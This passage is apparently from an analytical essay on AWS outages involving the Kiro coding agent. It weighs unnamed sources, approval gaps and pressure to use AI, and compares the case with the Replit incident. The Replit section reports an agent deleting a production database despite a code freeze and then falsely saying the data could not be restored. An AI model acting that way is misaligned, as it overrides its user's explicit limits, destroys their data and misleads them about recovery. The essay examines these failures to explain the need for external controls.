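Amazon could narrow the possibilities by saying whether an engineer who typed the same command by hand in December 2025 would have needed a colleague's approval. If so, that would suggest an exemption for agents, a neglected rule or a role that bypassed the approval system; otherwise, it would suggest a gap in the rules.

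### Objections

Two outages are too few to show how often engineers skipped approval. Outages will also overrepresent changes that nobody else has checked, because those changes are more likely to go wrong.

Suppose engineers skip approval for 5% of the changes their agents make, and an unapproved change is 20 times as likely to cause an outage. The share of outages that follow a skipped approval is then:

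(0.05 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 51%

Even if engineers got approval 95% of the time, the chance that two outages would both involve a skipped approval is about 26%, so the pattern the employees described would not be surprising. It would show that approval matters, but not that AWS had generally abandoned it.

Another weakness is that the sources are unnamed. Some employees had reasons to resent Amazon's AI policy, including the job cuts and the restrictions on Claude Code, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a newspaper. But four people described the December outage to the Financial Times, and Amazon's account matches theirs on which tool was involved and on the excessive permissions. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the story, though they may have emphasised the parts that made Kiro look bad.

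The senior AWS employee who called the outages foreseeable did so after they happened, when the danger was obvious. A warning from before December about agents' permissions would be strong evidence of hasty deployment, but no such warning from inside AWS is public.

The most serious objection is that nobody has connected the pressure to either incident. The engineer in the December incident may have used Kiro to satisfy a manager, or because it was the best tool for the job. The weekly target concerned coding in general and didn't require anyone to let an agent work alone on a live system. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, argued that an outage is the fault of the engineer who lets the tool "run wild", and an engineer can do that without encouragement from management.

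This is a good objection to blaming the target for a particular outage, but a weaker one to the claim that pressure raised the overall risk, because pressure can lead more engineers to use agents and leave each less time to check the results. An Amazon software engineer told Bansal that pushing people to use AI for everything would cause more errors of this kind. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some clients, not specifically AWS, were struggling with "lazy engineering". He said their developers were under pressure to deliver faster and gave AI too much freedom.

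Amazon could use its own records to check whether teams had more outages per change after their managers started pushing AI use. If they didn't, Amazon would have a much better reply to its critics than saying there was no formal mandate.

### Whether Amazon was unusual

Other large companies also encouraged employees to compete over AI use, so Amazon's pressure on its engineers was fairly ordinary for the industry. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. 404 Media reported that Salesforce has a similar leaderboard with badges.

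The failure itself was, too. In July 2025, the month AWS launched Kiro, Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people build apps by describing what they want. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to his public account on X, it deleted the app's production database anyway, then wrongly told him the data could not be restored.

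Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, he said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

In both cases, an agent could delete something in production because nothing outside the agent prevented it. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, so it left the agent's permissions unchanged. Both companies announced controls after the damage.

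Lemkin was a customer working alone, with no colleague to approve the agent's work, whereas the AWS engineer worked for a company with an elaborate release process, where, according to employees, changes normally got a second approval. Lemkin had also told the agent not to make changes, while nobody has said what the AWS engineer told Kiro.

The remedies also differ. Replit's separation of databases limits what the agent can reach, even if the agent chooses badly and the user isn't paying attention, whereas the only remedy AWS described in any detail depends on a colleague. AWS now recommends an approach similar to Replit's to its customers. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an AWS product manager explains why isolated development accounts make safe sandboxes for agents.

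The Replit case also weakens any claim that AWS couldn't have anticipated the problem. It attracted wide attention about five months before the Cost Explorer outage, so AWS had enough time to ask whether Kiro could delete a production system and who would have to approve the deletion.

Surveys suggest that loose supervision of AI was common. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, published in January 2026 and reported by TechTarget, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to a project's shared record). SonarSource sells code-checking software, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. The survey also concerned code, not commands sent to live systems. The closest evidence on permissions is Anthropic's finding that most Claude Code users had at some point turned off or loosened its permission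 prompts. That finding covers what users allowed on their own computers, so it doesn't show how many companies let agents inherit access to production systems.

Amazon's lapse therefore looks typical of how companies were adopting coding agents in 2025, which makes it less likely that AWS was unusually reckless. But AWS was much better placed than most to avoid it. Replit had to build the separation its product lacked, whereas AWS already sold the permission tools that could have kept Kiro from deleting anything in production.
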